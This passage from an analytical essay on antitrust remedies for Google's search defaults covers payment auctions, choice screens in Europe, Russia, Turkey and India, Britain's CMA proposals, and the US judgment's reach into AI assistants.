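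Neither case involves phones, where the most valuable defaults are. The economists could not run parts of their experiment on phones, and they warn that switching may take more effort there. The best available evidence is a 2020 projection by Google that it would lose between 60 and 80 percent of its searches on Apple's mobile devices if Apple made another search engine the default. Google projected that this would cost it $28.2 billion to $32.7 billion in net revenue.

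This forecast has never been tested, but Google's staff made it for business planning, so they had good reason to be accurate. It implies that most iPhone searches would stay with the new default. That would be a larger loss for Google than any in the experiment, where Bing kept about 40 percent of the default change group's searches.

Many of the lost searches in the forecast could come from iPhone owners who prefer Google but never get round to restoring it, like the participants who forgot to change back. The forecast therefore does not show that iPhone owners would be content with the replacement. Google could have good reason to pay Apple about $20 billion a year even if nearly all of Apple's customers think Google has the best search engine.

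## Whether paying for a default is competition or exclusion

A default is worth paying for even if most people would choose the same product anyway, because it also brings in those who wouldn't. Companies in many industries buy similar advantages. For example, a cereal maker may pay a supermarket for the shelf at eye level, and the supermarket can use the money to lower prices. If several cereal makers want the shelf, the one that expects to sell the most can usually offer the most.

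In its opening appeal brief, Google (2026) describes its browser deals as a similar trade. Apple has search traffic but no search engine to make money from it, and Google can make money only from searches that reach it. Google tries to do so with only about a fifth of the searches it receives, such as those for a cheap hotel in Chicago. The two companies split the income. Bidding can reward quality because a search engine that people like can afford to offer more.

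Companies compete for a default contract before it starts, and the winner may then face little competition. That need not be harmful if the losers can make a better offer when the contract ends. But a dominant company may be able to outbid them every time, sometimes for reasons that have little to do with the quality of its search engine.

### What the default is worth to each bidder

Suppose a phone maker's customers make 1,000 searches. If the dominant search engine (the incumbent) is the default, it gets 950 of them and its rival gets 50. If the rival is the default, each gets 500. The incumbent earns $30 per 1,000 searches and the rival earns $15. The figures in this example are invented.

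| | Income if the incumbent is the default | Income if the rival is the default | Value of the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | $28.50 | $15.00 | $13.50 |
| Rival | $0.75 | $7.50 | $6.75 |

The default moves 450 searches whichever company wins it, but those searches are worth twice as much to the incumbent. The rival should stop bidding at $6.75, so the incumbent can win with a bid of $6.76 and keep about half of what the default is worth to it.

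Search engines usually offer a percentage of their income instead of a fixed sum. If the rival offered everything it earned as the default, the phone maker would get $7.50. The incumbent could beat that with 27 percent of its $28.50. At 36 percent, the share Apple was getting from Google, the incumbent would pay $10.26. So Apple could turn down all of Bing's advertising revenue and still get more money. A rival that offers $7.50 is also paying more than the default is worth to it today, so it must expect a later benefit, such as more data.

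The incumbent wins this auction because it earns more per search. If the rival also earned $30 per 1,000 searches, the default would be worth $13.50 to both. The incumbent's extra income could be entirely lawful, for example if it matches ads to searches more accurately. Some of it could also come from monopoly pricing, which Mehta found in Google's case. Even if competition had held the incumbent's income to $20, though, the default would still be worth $9 to it, which is more than the rival can bid. Proof that Google overcharged advertisers therefore would not show that it would have lost the contracts without the overcharge.

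### Protecting the monopoly raises the bid

The example so far assumes that ad prices stay the same whoever wins the default. But if the rival had half the searches, advertisers would have a real alternative. Suppose this cut the incumbent's income from $30 to $25 per 1,000 searches. After losing the default, it would earn only $12.50 from its half of every 1,000 searches. Keeping the default would then be worth $16, which is $2.50 more than before because it also protects the incumbent's ad prices.

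That gain can decide the auction even if the rival is just as good at selling ads. Suppose both companies earn $30 per 1,000 searches while the incumbent has the default, but $25 if the rival takes it. The default is then worth $16 to the incumbent and $11 to the rival. The $5 difference is how much their combined income would fall if the rival won. Advertisers would save that $5, but they don't bid in the auction.

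Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made this argument in a 1982 paper on why monopolists acquire patents to keep newcomers out. *Brief of Economists and Legal & Technology Scholars as Amici Curiae* (Cooper, Fletcher, Gaynor et al., 2026) applies it to search and predicts that Google will win every default it may bid for. That prediction is too strong, since Yahoo won the Firefox default in 2014. But Firefox later went back to Google, and the argument explains why such losses should be rare.

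In both versions of the example, the incumbent outbids the rival because the two companies would earn more in total with the incumbent as the default. In the first version, the total is higher because more searches go to the company that earns more from each one. In the second, it is higher because advertisers pay higher prices. Google's account of its contracts resembles the first version, and the enforcers' account resembles the second. Both effects can be present at once, and the winning bid alone cannot show how much each contributed.

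Google's test for exclusion is whether its conduct stopped rivals from winning with a better product or a better offer. In this auction, a better product might not lead to a better offer, because a newcomer with more useful results could have too few advertisers to match the incumbent's payment. Browser makers have some reason to care about quality, since a bad default drives users away, but they also care about the money.

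### How scale widens the gap

The incumbent can use what it learns during one contract to bid more for the next. Suppose its income per 1,000 searches rises by $2 over each contract while the rival's stays at $15. After three contracts, the default is worth $16.20 to the incumbent and still $6.75 to the rival, so the gap has grown from $6.75 to $9.45.

If the incumbent's results improve too, more people will return to it when the rival is the default. Suppose the incumbent now gets 600 of the 1,000 searches in that case, instead of 500. The default then moves only 350 searches and is worth $12.60 to the incumbent and $5.25 to the rival. The incumbent can win the default for less because the rival has become weaker.

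Evidence about defaults is hard to interpret. Hovenkamp warns that a default may have little effect on today's market shares because earlier defaults have already damaged the competition. However, we would also expect a small effect if the incumbent had always been much better.

A patient rival would bid more for the default than it would gain immediately, to catch up with the incumbent, but the incumbent has a similar reason to bid more to prevent that. How fast the gap between them widens is uncertain. Allcott and colleagues found that giving Bing all of Google's click data would improve its results only slightly, so the growing advantage may come more from advertising income and investment than from better results.

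### When a weaker firm's default helps

Erik Hovenkamp's model adds something that the auction leaves out, which is how a search engine treats its users once it has the default. It has two search engines, one of them dominant because its technology is better. Users pay nothing, but each company chooses how much to burden them with ads, data collection or results distorted to suit advertisers. A search engine also improves as more people use it. The dominant company's share of users is

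1/2 + (L − A) / [2(t − η)].

L is the default search engine's lead in quality over its rival, including any advantage from being the default. A is how much more its advertising bothers users than the rival's does. The variable t is the strength of people's personal tastes, and η is how much a search engine improves with use. If t is 1, raising η from 0 to 0.5 doubles the effect of the same small switching cost, because when a few people stay with the default, it improves and more people then prefer it.

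A company with a larger lead can also show more ads without losing many users. In the simplest version of the model, the dominant company's heavier advertising cancels four-fifths of its lead, and only the remaining fifth increases its market share. A default can therefore make the service noticeably worse for users while market shares barely change.

Hovenkamp finds that making the dominant search engine the default on every browser harms users unless η is more than about two-thirds of t. If learning is much stronger than that, users may be better off with one large search engine than with two smaller ones. He thinks this is unlikely because each additional search improves a large search engine less. Making the weaker search engine the default everywhere also harms users, usually more, because most of them prefer the dominant one.

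A default on only a small part of the market can leave users as a whole better off. Suppose Google is the default on Safari and Bing on Firefox. Google loses some Firefox users and responds by showing fewer ads. Under the model's assumption that Google shows the same amount of advertising in every browser, Safari users who prefer Google also see fewer ads, without having to change any settings. Firefox users are worse off, but if Firefox's share is small enough, the gains to Safari users can outweigh their losses.

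A startup also invests more in a new search engine if it expects to get a default of its own, and less if the dominant company is the default. Hovenkamp therefore suggests treating these agreements like exclusive dealing, which is lawful in moderation but can be illegal if it covers too much of the market.

In the model, advertisers gain from the dominant company's default because it exposes users to more advertising, whereas Mehta found that Google's contracts let Google overcharge them. The model compares a default with a neutral choice screen, but a ban on payments might not produce such a screen, because Apple could keep Google as the default without being paid.

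### Why Mehta declined to ban the payments

In September 2025 Mehta declined "at this time" to impose a proposed ban on almost all search-related payments from Google to distributors, including revenue shares that did not depend on exclusivity. He still called the bases for the ban "sound". Distributors would have to seek income from other search engines, which could make rivals compete for defaults and encourage Apple to build a search engine. The ban would also take away some of the benefit Google had gained from breaking the law.

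His first main reason was the risk to distributors, who would have to either keep Google and receive nothing or sell the default to a weaker search engine for less than Google had paid. If they kept Google, it would get nearly the same searches at a fraction of the cost. Ending the payments to Apple alone would save Google tens of billions of dollars, which it could spend on improving its products and extending its lead.

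If distributors switched, many users would go back to Google, leaving less revenue to share. Rivals would also bid less because they would no longer have to beat Google. Hovenkamp agrees about the bidding and adds that some browsers might struggle without Google's money. Mehta was particularly worried about Mozilla and other small browser developers. Eddy Cue of Apple testified that losing the revenue "just lets us do less". Mehta also feared that Android phone makers would invest less in the United States and that phones would become more expensive. He could not say that any of this would happen, but he thought the risk was large enough to refuse the ban. His second main reason was that, if it did happen, consumers would face higher prices, less innovation and less competition.

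The fear about phone prices may be misplaced. Hovenkamp cites research by Francesco Decarolis and two co-authors on choice screens abroad, which removed Google's defaults from the affected phones with no apparent effect on sales or prices. Most phone sales also add little search revenue. For example, when someone replaces an old iPhone with a new one, Apple gains few additional searches. The risk to Mozilla is more serious because Mozilla gets most of its income from Google.

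Mehta was also more willing to allow the payments than at the end of the first phase of the case, because hundreds of billions of dollars were now going into generative AI. He thought AI companies were in a better position to compete with Google than any traditional search company had been in decades, except perhaps Microsoft. This gave him "hope that Google will not simply outbid competitors for distribution" and made him cautious about handicapping Google in a competitive field. He said he would reconsider a ban on the payments, or a milder measure, if his other remedies did not substantially restore competition.

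### The enforcers' answer

According to MLex's *US DOJ, states argue appeal of Google Search ruling* (2026), the enforcers told the appeals court in July that Mehta had made "one legal error" by refusing the ban without deciding whether competition could recover without it. The U.S. Department of Justice argues that a judge must answer that question first and may consider hardship to other companies only when choosing among remedies that would work.

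The department relies on a 1961 Supreme Court decision about stock that the chemical company du Pont had acquired illegally. The trial judge had let du Pont keep the stock but required it to pass on the voting rights, because a forced sale would hurt innocent stockholders. The Supreme Court ruled that this hardship could not justify an ineffective remedy, and ordered du Pont to sell. By the same reasoning, Apple's lost income could not justify leaving the search market closed.

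Mehta had also cited a study predicting that a ban would reduce Google's market share but make consumers worse off, since most currently prefer Google. The Justice Department replies that the study did not measure the long-term benefits of competition. It warns that if judges gave short-term losses this much weight, the most entrenched monopolists would face the weakest remedies, because their products would look better partly from having held rivals back and their partners would depend on their money.

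The department also says Mehta left one harm unaddressed. He had found that Google's payments discouraged Apple from entering search, and Apple can still receive them under a non-exclusive contract. Hovenkamp is less troubled. When the threat of entry makes a company offer its trading partner better terms, economists usually welcome the result, even if the partner then stays out. He would be concerned if Apple had agreed to limit a competing search engine. The 2016 term that discouraged Apple from answering more queries on its own comes closer to that.

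Several outside groups support the enforcers. The American Antitrust Institute, in *AAI Urges DC Circuit to Affirm Google's Liability but Strengthen Remedy* (2026), objects that Mehta condemned paying for defaults in his first ruling but let it continue in his second. The American Economic Liberties Project argues that his hope about AI amounted to doubt about whether competition would recover, and that the law required him to resolve such doubt in the enforcers' favour.

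Law360 reports the state enforcers' complaint that Google will buy future defaults with the proceeds of its past conduct. That is a good reason to take away what Google gained illegally. But in the worked auction, the incumbent can win without past profits because current income from the default covers its price. Taking away its savings would not change the result unless its advantage in income per search also shrank.

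The department thinks Mehta's offer to reconsider is not enough because consumers would bear the harm in the meantime. The standard for reopening the question is also unsettled. Google says the enforcers would have to show changed circumstances, while the enforcers say they would only have to show that the order had failed to restore competition.

### What a ban would do in the example

In the worked example, the outcome of a ban also depends heavily on how the phone maker responds. Suppose the phone maker has two equal groups of phones, each group makes 1,000 searches, and the rival would pay $5 for the default on each group. The last row of the table describes a compromise in which the incumbent may pay for the default on only half of the phones.

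| Arrangement | Phone maker receives | Incumbent keeps | Rival's searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent pays 36% on all phones | $20.52 | $36.48 | 100 |
| Ban, phone maker keeps the incumbent | $0 | $57.00 | 100 |
| Ban, phone maker switches to the rival | $10.00 | $30.00 | 1,000 |
| Incumbent pays on half, rival has the rest | $15.26 | $33.24 | 550 |

If the phone maker keeps the incumbent, the ban gives the incumbent another $20.52 and the rival nothing. Mehta's worry about a windfall therefore bears on whether the ban would work as well as whether it is fair, and the enforcers' argument from the du Pont case does not resolve it. The Justice Department responds by citing the judge's own statement that distributors would have to look elsewhere for revenue. In the example, the phone maker would give up $10 by keeping the incumbent, but it might still do so if it expected to lose more than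 that from customers unhappy with a switch.

Competition among rivals would make a switch more likely. A single rival could offer the phone maker very little once the incumbent had to stop bidding, but two equally good rivals would bid the price up toward $6.75 for each group. Well-funded AI companies might provide that competition, which would reduce the harm to distributors that Mehta feared from a ban.

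It is less clear that the boom makes a ban unnecessary. Having plenty of capital does not make a default more valuable. To outbid the incumbent at $13.50, an AI company taking the rival's place would have to earn more than $30 per 1,000 searches, or nearly $36 if the incumbent was also protecting its ad prices. Otherwise it would lose money on the contract in the hope of earning more later. Investors have been willing to fund such losses, which is the best support for Mehta's hope, but they may not do so for contract after contract.

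The compromise in the table is a simplified version of "Pay for Half", which Cooper and colleagues proposed to the appeals court. Distributors would have to assign the defaults at random so that Google did not get all the most profitable users. The economists suggest capping the share of revenue Google pays at 40 percent, because otherwise it could double its payment on half of the devices in return for an unspoken promise to make it the default on the others. Independent browsers would be exempt, which addresses Mehta's concern about Mozilla.

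In the example, this costs the phone maker about a quarter of its income, compared with half or more under a full ban, and gives the rival more than five times as many searches as today. But the phone maker could still leave the incumbent as the unpaid default on the other half. Random defaults would also give two buyers of the same iPhone different search engines, while Apple designs its products to work alike. Cue asked at trial, "why would we give an inferior experience on a Mac versus a phone".

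## Whether choice screens and unbundling orders open a market

A ban on default payments is still a proposal, but regulators have tried two milder remedies. An unbundling order requires a company to offer separately two products it used to supply only together. A choice screen asks users to pick a browser or search engine from a list. In most places where regulators have used these remedies, the dominant product lost little market share. But in Russia and Turkey, Google's share of mobile search fell by more than 10 percentage points, so the weak results elsewhere must be due to something other than the basic idea behind the remedies.

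### Unbundling that gave nobody a reason to unbundle

In March 2004, the European Commission ordered Microsoft to offer a version of Windows without Windows Media Player, its music and video player. The Commission hoped that rivals such as RealPlayer would compete to be installed in its place. But the order let Microsoft keep selling the full version and did not require a lower price for the reduced one, and Microsoft charged the same for both. By 2006, no PC maker had installed the reduced version, Windows XP N, and Microsoft reported that it had sold fewer than 2,000 copies, compared with about 35 million copies of Windows XP in Europe.

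PC makers could already add RealPlayer to the full version of Windows XP, so XP N gave them one program fewer for the same price. Its failure is therefore weak evidence of which media player people preferred. A discount would have made a better test. The market changed anyway, as people took up Apple's iTunes for music and began watching video in web pages.

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google Android* (2026), the Commission's 2018 decision on Android covered Play Store licences and revenue-share agreements similar to those in the American case. It also covered contracts in which manufacturers promised not to sell devices running versions of Android that Google had not approved. Manufacturers had to make that promise before they could preinstall Google Search or the Play Store.

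In 2022, the EU's General Court annulled the part of the Commission's decision about revenue shares because the analysis contained errors, and cut the fine from €4.34 billion to €4.125 billion. The Court of Justice dismissed Google's appeal on July 2, 2026, which ended the case eight years after the decision. It held that the Commission does not always have to work out what the market would have looked like without the contracts. It also accepted that people tend to stay with preinstalled apps, and that Google had not shown that quality alone explained their behaviour. Google's supporters want the American appeals court to require a comparison with a market without the contracts, and the European ruling does not bind that court. The two legal systems have so far reached opposite results on revenue shares, since Judge Mehta ruled against the American agreements.

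The Commission told Google to end the illegal conduct but let the company decide how. In October 2018, Google began charging manufacturers up to $40 a phone in Europe for the Play Store and related apps, and offered Search and Chrome under separate free licences. It could also pay manufacturers to place those two apps prominently. The order meant manufacturers no longer had to carry Google's search engine, but one that left out Search and Chrome would still owe the fee and would give up payments that might have covered it.

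India's competition authority imposed a similar remedy in October 2022, along with a fine of about 13.4 billion rupees ($162 million). It told Google to stop tying the Play Store to its other apps and to let users choose a search engine when they set up a phone. In January 2023, after India's Supreme Court declined to suspend the order, Google announced that manufacturers could license its apps individually and that new phones would show a choice screen. In March, an appeals tribunal upheld the fine but struck out four of the ten instructions, including one that would have let users remove Google's preinstalled apps. Google had well over 95 percent of Indian searches before the order and has kept roughly that share since. Manufacturers were free to install another search engine, but no rival had many Indian users.

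### The browser ballot

After the failure of XP N, the Commission tried letting users choose. From March 2010, under a commitment Microsoft had made in 2009, Windows users in Europe whose default was Internet Explorer saw a "ballot" of 12 browsers. The five most popular appeared first, in random order, and people had to scroll sideways to see the other seven. The makers of those seven feared that few people would scroll. According to eWeek's *Microsoft's EU Browser Choice Screen Protested by Smaller Browser Vendors*, Microsoft answered that it could not change the design by itself because the Commission had already settled the balance between large and small browsers.

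Internet Explorer's share in Europe then fell steeply. eWeek's *EU Browser Ballot Was Costly for Microsoft in Fines, Market Share* credits the ballot, and reports that Chrome's share of the European market rose from about 10 percent in 2009 to 45 percent several years later. But Chrome also grew fast in countries where Microsoft showed no ballot. *Active Choice vs. Inertia?* (Vasquez Duque, 2023) makes a fairer comparison, between the changes in Europe and those in similar developed countries that had no ballot. The International Center for Law & Economics, which opposes new choice screens, says studies of the Microsoft ballot and the later Android screen found effects that were "modest and short-lived".

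Microsoft accidentally tested the ballot's effect when a Windows 7 update left it out from May 2011 until July 2012. About 15 million people never saw it. The Commission took more than a year to discover the omission, and in 2013 it fined Microsoft €561 million. Mozilla estimated that it lost six to nine million Firefox downloads because the ballot was missing. That is about half the number of people affected, which seems too high for one browser among 12, and many people who download a browser soon stop using it. If the ballot had been getting many users to switch browsers each month, the Commission would probably have noticed its absence sooner.

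### Google's auction for places on the list

From April 2019, Google's first choice screen for Android in Europe appeared when people opened the Play Store after an update. It offered five search apps and five browsers to download, according to the online appendix to Decarolis, Li and Paternollo's *Competition and Defaults in Online Search*. Someone who downloaded DuckDuckGo there still had Google as the search engine in the home-screen widget and in Chrome.

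In March 2020, Google moved its search engine choice screen to the set-up of new phones and tablets, and the user's choice now decided which search engine the search widget and Chrome used. But the screen listed only four search engines, and the three besides Google had to win their places in quarterly auctions in each country. Each company bid the amount it would pay Google every time someone picked its search engine. The three highest bidders won and paid the fourth-highest bid for each selection.

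This design favoured search engines that earned a lot per user over those that many people wanted. Suppose that 8 of every 100 people would pick a privacy-focused search engine that earns €2 from each of them, and 2 of every 100 would pick an ad-heavy one that earns €5 (the numbers are invented). The privacy-focused engine could bid up to €2 per selection and the ad-heavy one up to €5, so the ad-heavy engine would win the place even though only a quarter as many people would pick it. If Google had charged for each appearance on the screen instead, the privacy-focused engine would have won, because 100 appearances would be worth €16 to it and only €10 to the ad-heavy one.

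The Stanford economist Michael Ostrovsky described this problem soon after the auctions began, and Newswise reports that results from 31 countries were consistent with his theory. DuckDuckGo, Ecosia and three other search engines complained publicly in October 2020. From September 2021, Google let companies appear for free and lengthened the list to 12. The five most popular search engines in each country come first, in random order, followed by up to seven others that Google picks at random.

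The auction may have affected Google's share less than its critics expected. In the working-paper version of their study, Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2023) found that the extra use of rival search engines in Europe, though small in total, went to viable competitors and not just to companies that had exploited the auction.

### Why Google lost more in Russia and Turkey

The best evidence on search remedies comes from comparing countries. *Competition and Defaults in Online Search* (Decarolis, Li and Paternollo, 2025) measures how Google's share of mobile search changed after three interventions, relative to countries that had not intervened.

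| Place | Who got to choose | Devices affected | Fall in Google's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Economic Area, from 2020 | Users | New Android devices | under 1 percentage point |
| Russia, from 2017 | Users, with manufacturers also free to preinstall rivals | New and existing Android devices | over 10 points |
| Turkey, from 2020 | Manufacturers | Android devices made for sale in Turkey | over 10 points |

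The Russian remedy began with a complaint from Yandex, the country's largest search company. Under a settlement in April 2017, Google paid 438 million roubles (about €7 million) and agreed to stop requiring manufacturers to exclude rival apps from their phones. It also had to ask users to choose between Google, Yandex and Mail.ru. The choice appeared on older phones through a Chrome update and on new phones from August.

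Part of the gap between Russia and Europe comes from how many people saw a screen. As a rough guide, the fall in Google's share is

(fraction of phones that showed the screen) × (Google's usual share − share of people who pick Google on the screen).

In their working paper, Decarolis and colleagues estimated that the choice screen reduced Google's share by about 3 percentage points on the European Android phones that showed it. Google would have lost about 0.75 points overall if a quarter of phones had shown the screen, and 3 points if all of them had, which is still far less than in Russia. Even 3 may be too high, because they estimated the overall European effect at just under 2 points in the working paper and below 1 in the published version.

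Most of the difference therefore must come from what people chose. When the Russian screen appeared, Yandex had about half of all searches in the country, slightly more than Google, according to Fortune's *Google Is Suggesting Other Search Engines for Russian Android Users* (2017). Many Russians used Yandex on their computers and then bought a phone that came with Google. They already knew which search engine they wanted, so they probably stayed on Google mainly because of inattention and the effort of switching, and a screen can remove both. A German who had never used DuckDuckGo or Ecosia had little reason to pick either.

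Putting the leading rival on the list does not solve this. Decarolis and colleagues also simulated European choice screens that always included each country's most popular alternative to Google, which the auction had sometimes left out. Google's share fell by only about 3 points, because even the most popular alternative had little support in most of Europe.

Turkey complicates the explanation, because Yandex was foreign and much less popular there than in Russia, and users saw no choice screen. The competition authority instead made Google rewrite its contracts so that manufacturers could give the home-screen widget and other defaults to any search engine. Google's first attempt still prevented changes to the default, and the authority imposed a daily fine of 0.05 percent of Google's Turkish turnover. After reports that Google would stop licensing its apps for new phones in Turkey, the two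 sides agreed on new contracts in January 2020.

Yandex had the money and the motive to pursue those defaults. Once it had them, inattentive users stayed with Yandex just as they had stayed with Google. A strong rival can be one that people already want, as in Russia, or one willing to pay manufacturers, as in Turkey. The European choice screen did not help the second kind of rival, which could not buy the default and had to wait for people to pick it. India freed manufacturers to deal with other companies, but none with Yandex's ambitions came forward.

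This evidence covers only two countries and one rival, and other things changed at the same time. Google removed its shopping service from Turkish search results in 2020 after a separate case, which could have made its search engine less useful there. The Russian screen also doesn't explain all of Yandex's lead today. *The Role of Search Engines* (2025) reports that Yandex's share had reached 75 percent, but Google stopped selling ads in Russia in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, and its Russian subsidiary went bankrupt.

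### Browser choice under the Digital Markets Act

Since March 2024, the DMA has required choice screens for browsers on iPhones and Android phones, and for search engines on Android and in Chrome. Small browsers have done better than the earlier record would suggest. From 15 months after the requirement took effect, people used Firefox an estimated 113 percent more on Apple's mobile devices than they would have without the requirement, and 12 percent more on Android. The same law applied to both companies, but Apple showed its screen to people who already owned an iPhone, while Android phones mostly showed it when people set up new devices.

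Mozilla's *Six Million Selections Later* reports that people have picked Firefox six million times on choice screens, or once every ten seconds. Some of them would have downloaded it anyway, so the comparison with a market without the rule is better evidence. According to *How is the DMA reshaping Big Tech's grip on the internet?* (Kiorri and Yilmaz, 2026), the Commission's first formal review of the DMA, in May 2026, found progress with caveats.

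The DMA screens have hardly affected the dominant products. Google Search and Chrome lost less than 2 percent of their market shares, according to a summary of Vasquez Duque's *The Magical Number 2 (Minus Two)* (2025) in Cooper and Arnao's *UK Competition and Markets Authority Consultation on Google's General Search Services* (2026). This is compatible with Firefox's success because Firefox had so few mobile users to begin with. If it started with 1 percent of browsing on iPhones, an increase of 113 percent would take it to just over 2 percent.

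Whether that counts as opening the market depends on the goal. Doubling Firefox's use on the iPhone could be very valuable to Mozilla, which needs users to justify developing a mobile browser, but it puts no visible pressure on Chrome or Safari.

### The American refusal and the argument about design

In 2025, American enforcers asked Judge Mehta to require choice screens on Google's own products and to make Google encourage its Android partners to show them. He declined both requests because experience abroad gave him little reason to think the screens would shift many users to rivals, and because he did not want a court to design Google's products. The screens had to help restore competition after an illegal monopoly, so it was not enough that some people might enjoy having a choice. The experiment by Allcott and colleagues also suggests that choice screens would shift few users, since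 people moved to Bing in large numbers only after using it.

Supporters of choice screens reply that his evidence came from poorly designed ones. Mozilla, which gains users from the screens, tested different designs in *Can browser choice screens be effective* (2023). People who saw the list only after clicking on the preinstalled browser chose that browser much more often than people who saw the list while setting up the device. Someone opening a browser is trying to reach a web page and will probably pick whatever gets her there. Apple's first DMA screen appeared when people opened Safari. Participants also preferred longer lists with more information about each browser, and choosing did not add significantly to set-up time.

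The order of the options had a strong effect too. Microsoft claimed to shuffle the five leading browsers on its ballot, but a programming mistake at first put Internet Explorer last among the five about half the time. Google's free list for Android shuffles the top five search engines in each country correctly, but an engine ranked sixth or lower can't get one of those five places, so newcomers miss the exposure that would help them become popular.

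The biggest shortcoming of existing choice screens is their coverage. *User Choice Conduct Requirement* (2026), from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, reports that only about 20 percent of Android devices in use there show Google's voluntary screen in an average year. Google's Pixel phones never show it, and neither does Chrome on computers or iPhones, which leaves out between 15 and 35 million devices a year. Even people who pick DuckDuckGo on the screen still get Google in Circle to Search, because Google has locked that feature to its own search engine. Anyone who misses the screen and wants to switch has to change Chrome and the search widget separately, and Chrome alone takes four to six steps.

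Because the screens reached only some users, the small national effects don't show how people respond when asked to choose. But the CMA also obtained figures for people who did see the screen, and a large majority chose Google in every month since April 2020, which limited coverage cannot explain. The gap between Firefox's growth on iPhones and on Android suggests that better design can multiply a screen's effect several times, but the gain would still be small for a search engine that few people like. Mehta was probably right that a choice screen alone would not have restored competition in American search. The Russian result suggests that his conclusion may not hold in a market with a rival that people already know and like.

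### Britain's attempt at a better screen

The CMA designated Google in October 2025 under a new British law that, like the DMA, lets a regulator impose duties on very large firms in advance. By late 2026, the CMA had imposed three requirements on Google. The first gives publishers control over how Google uses their content in AI features, and its main duties began to apply on December 3. The CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) requires Google to rank ordinary results by objective criteria, including in its AI features. The CMA's *Google search data portability conduct requirement* (2026) requires Google to provide free tools that transfer users' search data to another company if they agree.

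A choice-screen rule would be the fourth. The January draft called for a screen that users could not skip. It would appear on Android phones and in Chrome on any device, at first use and then every year. The draft also included a single setting for changing the default across a phone, and a "test-drive" that lets people try a search engine before deciding. The CMA's *Proposed User Choice CR roundtable summary* records that the regulator concentrated on Chrome and the search widget because they handle the most queries. Circle to Search would therefore stay with Google.

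The test-drive is the most promising addition because it addresses unfamiliarity, which no earlier screen did. In the September revision it lasts at least a week, according to *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants* (Rijo, 2026). But people would have to volunteer for it. Most of the Americans who tried Bing for two weeks were paid to do so, and far fewer people may volunteer out of curiosity.

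Google's *Response to CMA Consultation on Proposed Search Conduct Requirements* (2026) says that some of the January proposals would have "disproportionate and detrimental consequences" for users and businesses. The International Center for Law & Economics objects that yearly prompts would take time and attention from millions of people who have already made up their minds. The objection is reasonable if nearly all of them confirm Google every year. The September version uses a small reminder for the yearly prompt, which would take less of their time and attention than another full screen, but more people would ignore it.

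Cooper and Arnao, by contrast, criticize the plan for leaving Google's payments for defaults in place. A British iPhone owner who uses Safari would still start with Google and see no choice screen. The CMA has said it will consider the payment agreements in light of the American case. If Turkey is a guide, changing what manufacturers may sell could matter more than what the choice screen shows.

The September revision also changed which services could appear. The January criteria would have excluded most AI assistants because they required general search to be a core part of the service and its marketing. Publishers and a technology trade group wanted to keep assistants out, partly because the CMA had left Gemini out of Google's designation. OpenAI replied that Google's own search service already runs on AI models. The CMA (2026) now proposes to admit assistants that meet its criteria, including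 technical and security requirements, and expects to decide by the end of the year. Wraight (2026) reported in *CMA still weighing responses on Google search user choice rule* that the CMA was still analysing the responses in early November.

If the rule goes ahead and ChatGPT qualifies, the choice screen would offer British users a rival that many of them already use, which no search choice screen in western Europe has yet done. ChatGPT in Britain would resemble Yandex in Russia more than DuckDuckGo in Germany. It might still gain little from the screen, because people who like ChatGPT can open its app and may prefer to keep Google in the address bar for finding websites.

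## What the US order against Google changed, and how far it reaches into AI

Judge Mehta refused to require choice screens in the United States, but he ordered other remedies in a September 2025 opinion. The two sides disagreed about much of what the opinion meant, and he settled the wording in December in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025). The judgment bars Google from a range of exclusive deals for its search engine, browser and AI assistant, and requires it to share some data and search results with rivals. It took effect in February 2026 and lasts six years.

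The judgment limits how Google can distribute Gemini and entitles AI companies to some of Google's data, even though nobody at the first trial accused Google of doing anything illegal with a chatbot.

### Why a case about search covers chatbots

Mehta found in 2025 that chatbots and search engines overlap but are not interchangeable. People use both to find information, and chatbots often answer with links. But people also used chatbots to write text or code, and still relied on search engines to shop or find a particular website. AI could weaken or strengthen Google's position. Apple's Eddy Cue testified that Google searches in Safari had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots, but Google's searches nationwide had risen by 1.5 to 2 percent since it introduced AI Overviews.

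Google was well behind in chatbots at the time. It estimated in March 2025 that its Gemini app received about 140 million queries a day, compared with 1.2 billion for ChatGPT. Mehta worried that Google might catch up by using its existing contracts with phone makers and its control of the Play Store to make them carry Gemini, as it had made them carry its search widget.

Google also has a search index, which chatbots need because a language model's knowledge stops where its training data stops. Developers let models look things up in such an index, a technique called grounding. Witnesses described an "80-20 problem". A new company with enough money can fairly soon build an index that answers 80 percent of queries. The other 20 percent are rare queries that depend on obscure pages, and Google has a long lead in finding those pages.

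This argument is limited by the finding that Google considered using its search clicks and queries in the initial training of its Gemini models but decided that the benefit did not justify the cost. This suggests that Google's position in search helps an assistant find current information more than it helps Google build the underlying model.

Google objected that AI products were outside the markets in which it had broken the law. Mehta answered by citing the Microsoft case, in which the trial court in 2002 let the remedy cover newer technologies that could work similarly to the middleware Microsoft had excluded. The D.C. Circuit upheld that decision but warned that judges have less freedom when they write rules for the future, because such rules may stop a company from finding new ways to serve consumers.

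These precedents most clearly support Mehta's ban on Google repeating its old contracts with a new product. They give less support for providing data to AI companies, most of which had no product for Google's contracts to exclude. The best defence of providing that data is that the order is supposed to restore competition in search, and AI companies are the most likely to provide it.

### Which AI products count

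The enforcers wanted the order to cover every Google product that uses generative AI, which would have included features in Gmail and Google Photos. Google proposed a narrower list, mostly of mobile apps. Mehta explained his compromise in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). The order covers an AI product if one of its main functions is to answer questions on a wide variety of topics from a broad range of public information. Gemini meets this test. Google cannot avoid the order by moving a product to another part of its parent company, Alphabet, such as DeepMind.

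The definition fits the chatbots of 2025 well but may fit later products less well. For example, a separate Google assistant that mainly filled in forms or managed a calendar could fall outside it. The order also leaves out Chromebooks, the laptops that run Google's ChromeOS, because Chrome is an essential part of that system and the enforcers had never challenged the Chromebook contracts.

### What Google may no longer demand

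For devices sold in the United States, the judgment sets four main rules:

- Google may not make a licence for the Play Store, or for any other Google app, depend on a company's carrying Search, Chrome, Gemini or Google Assistant, its older voice assistant.
- Google may not make a phone maker or carrier leave out a rival's search engine, browser or AI product in return for a licence or payment.
- Google may not make payment for one access point depend on getting another, whether on the same device or a different one.
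- Any deal to place these products must end within a year.

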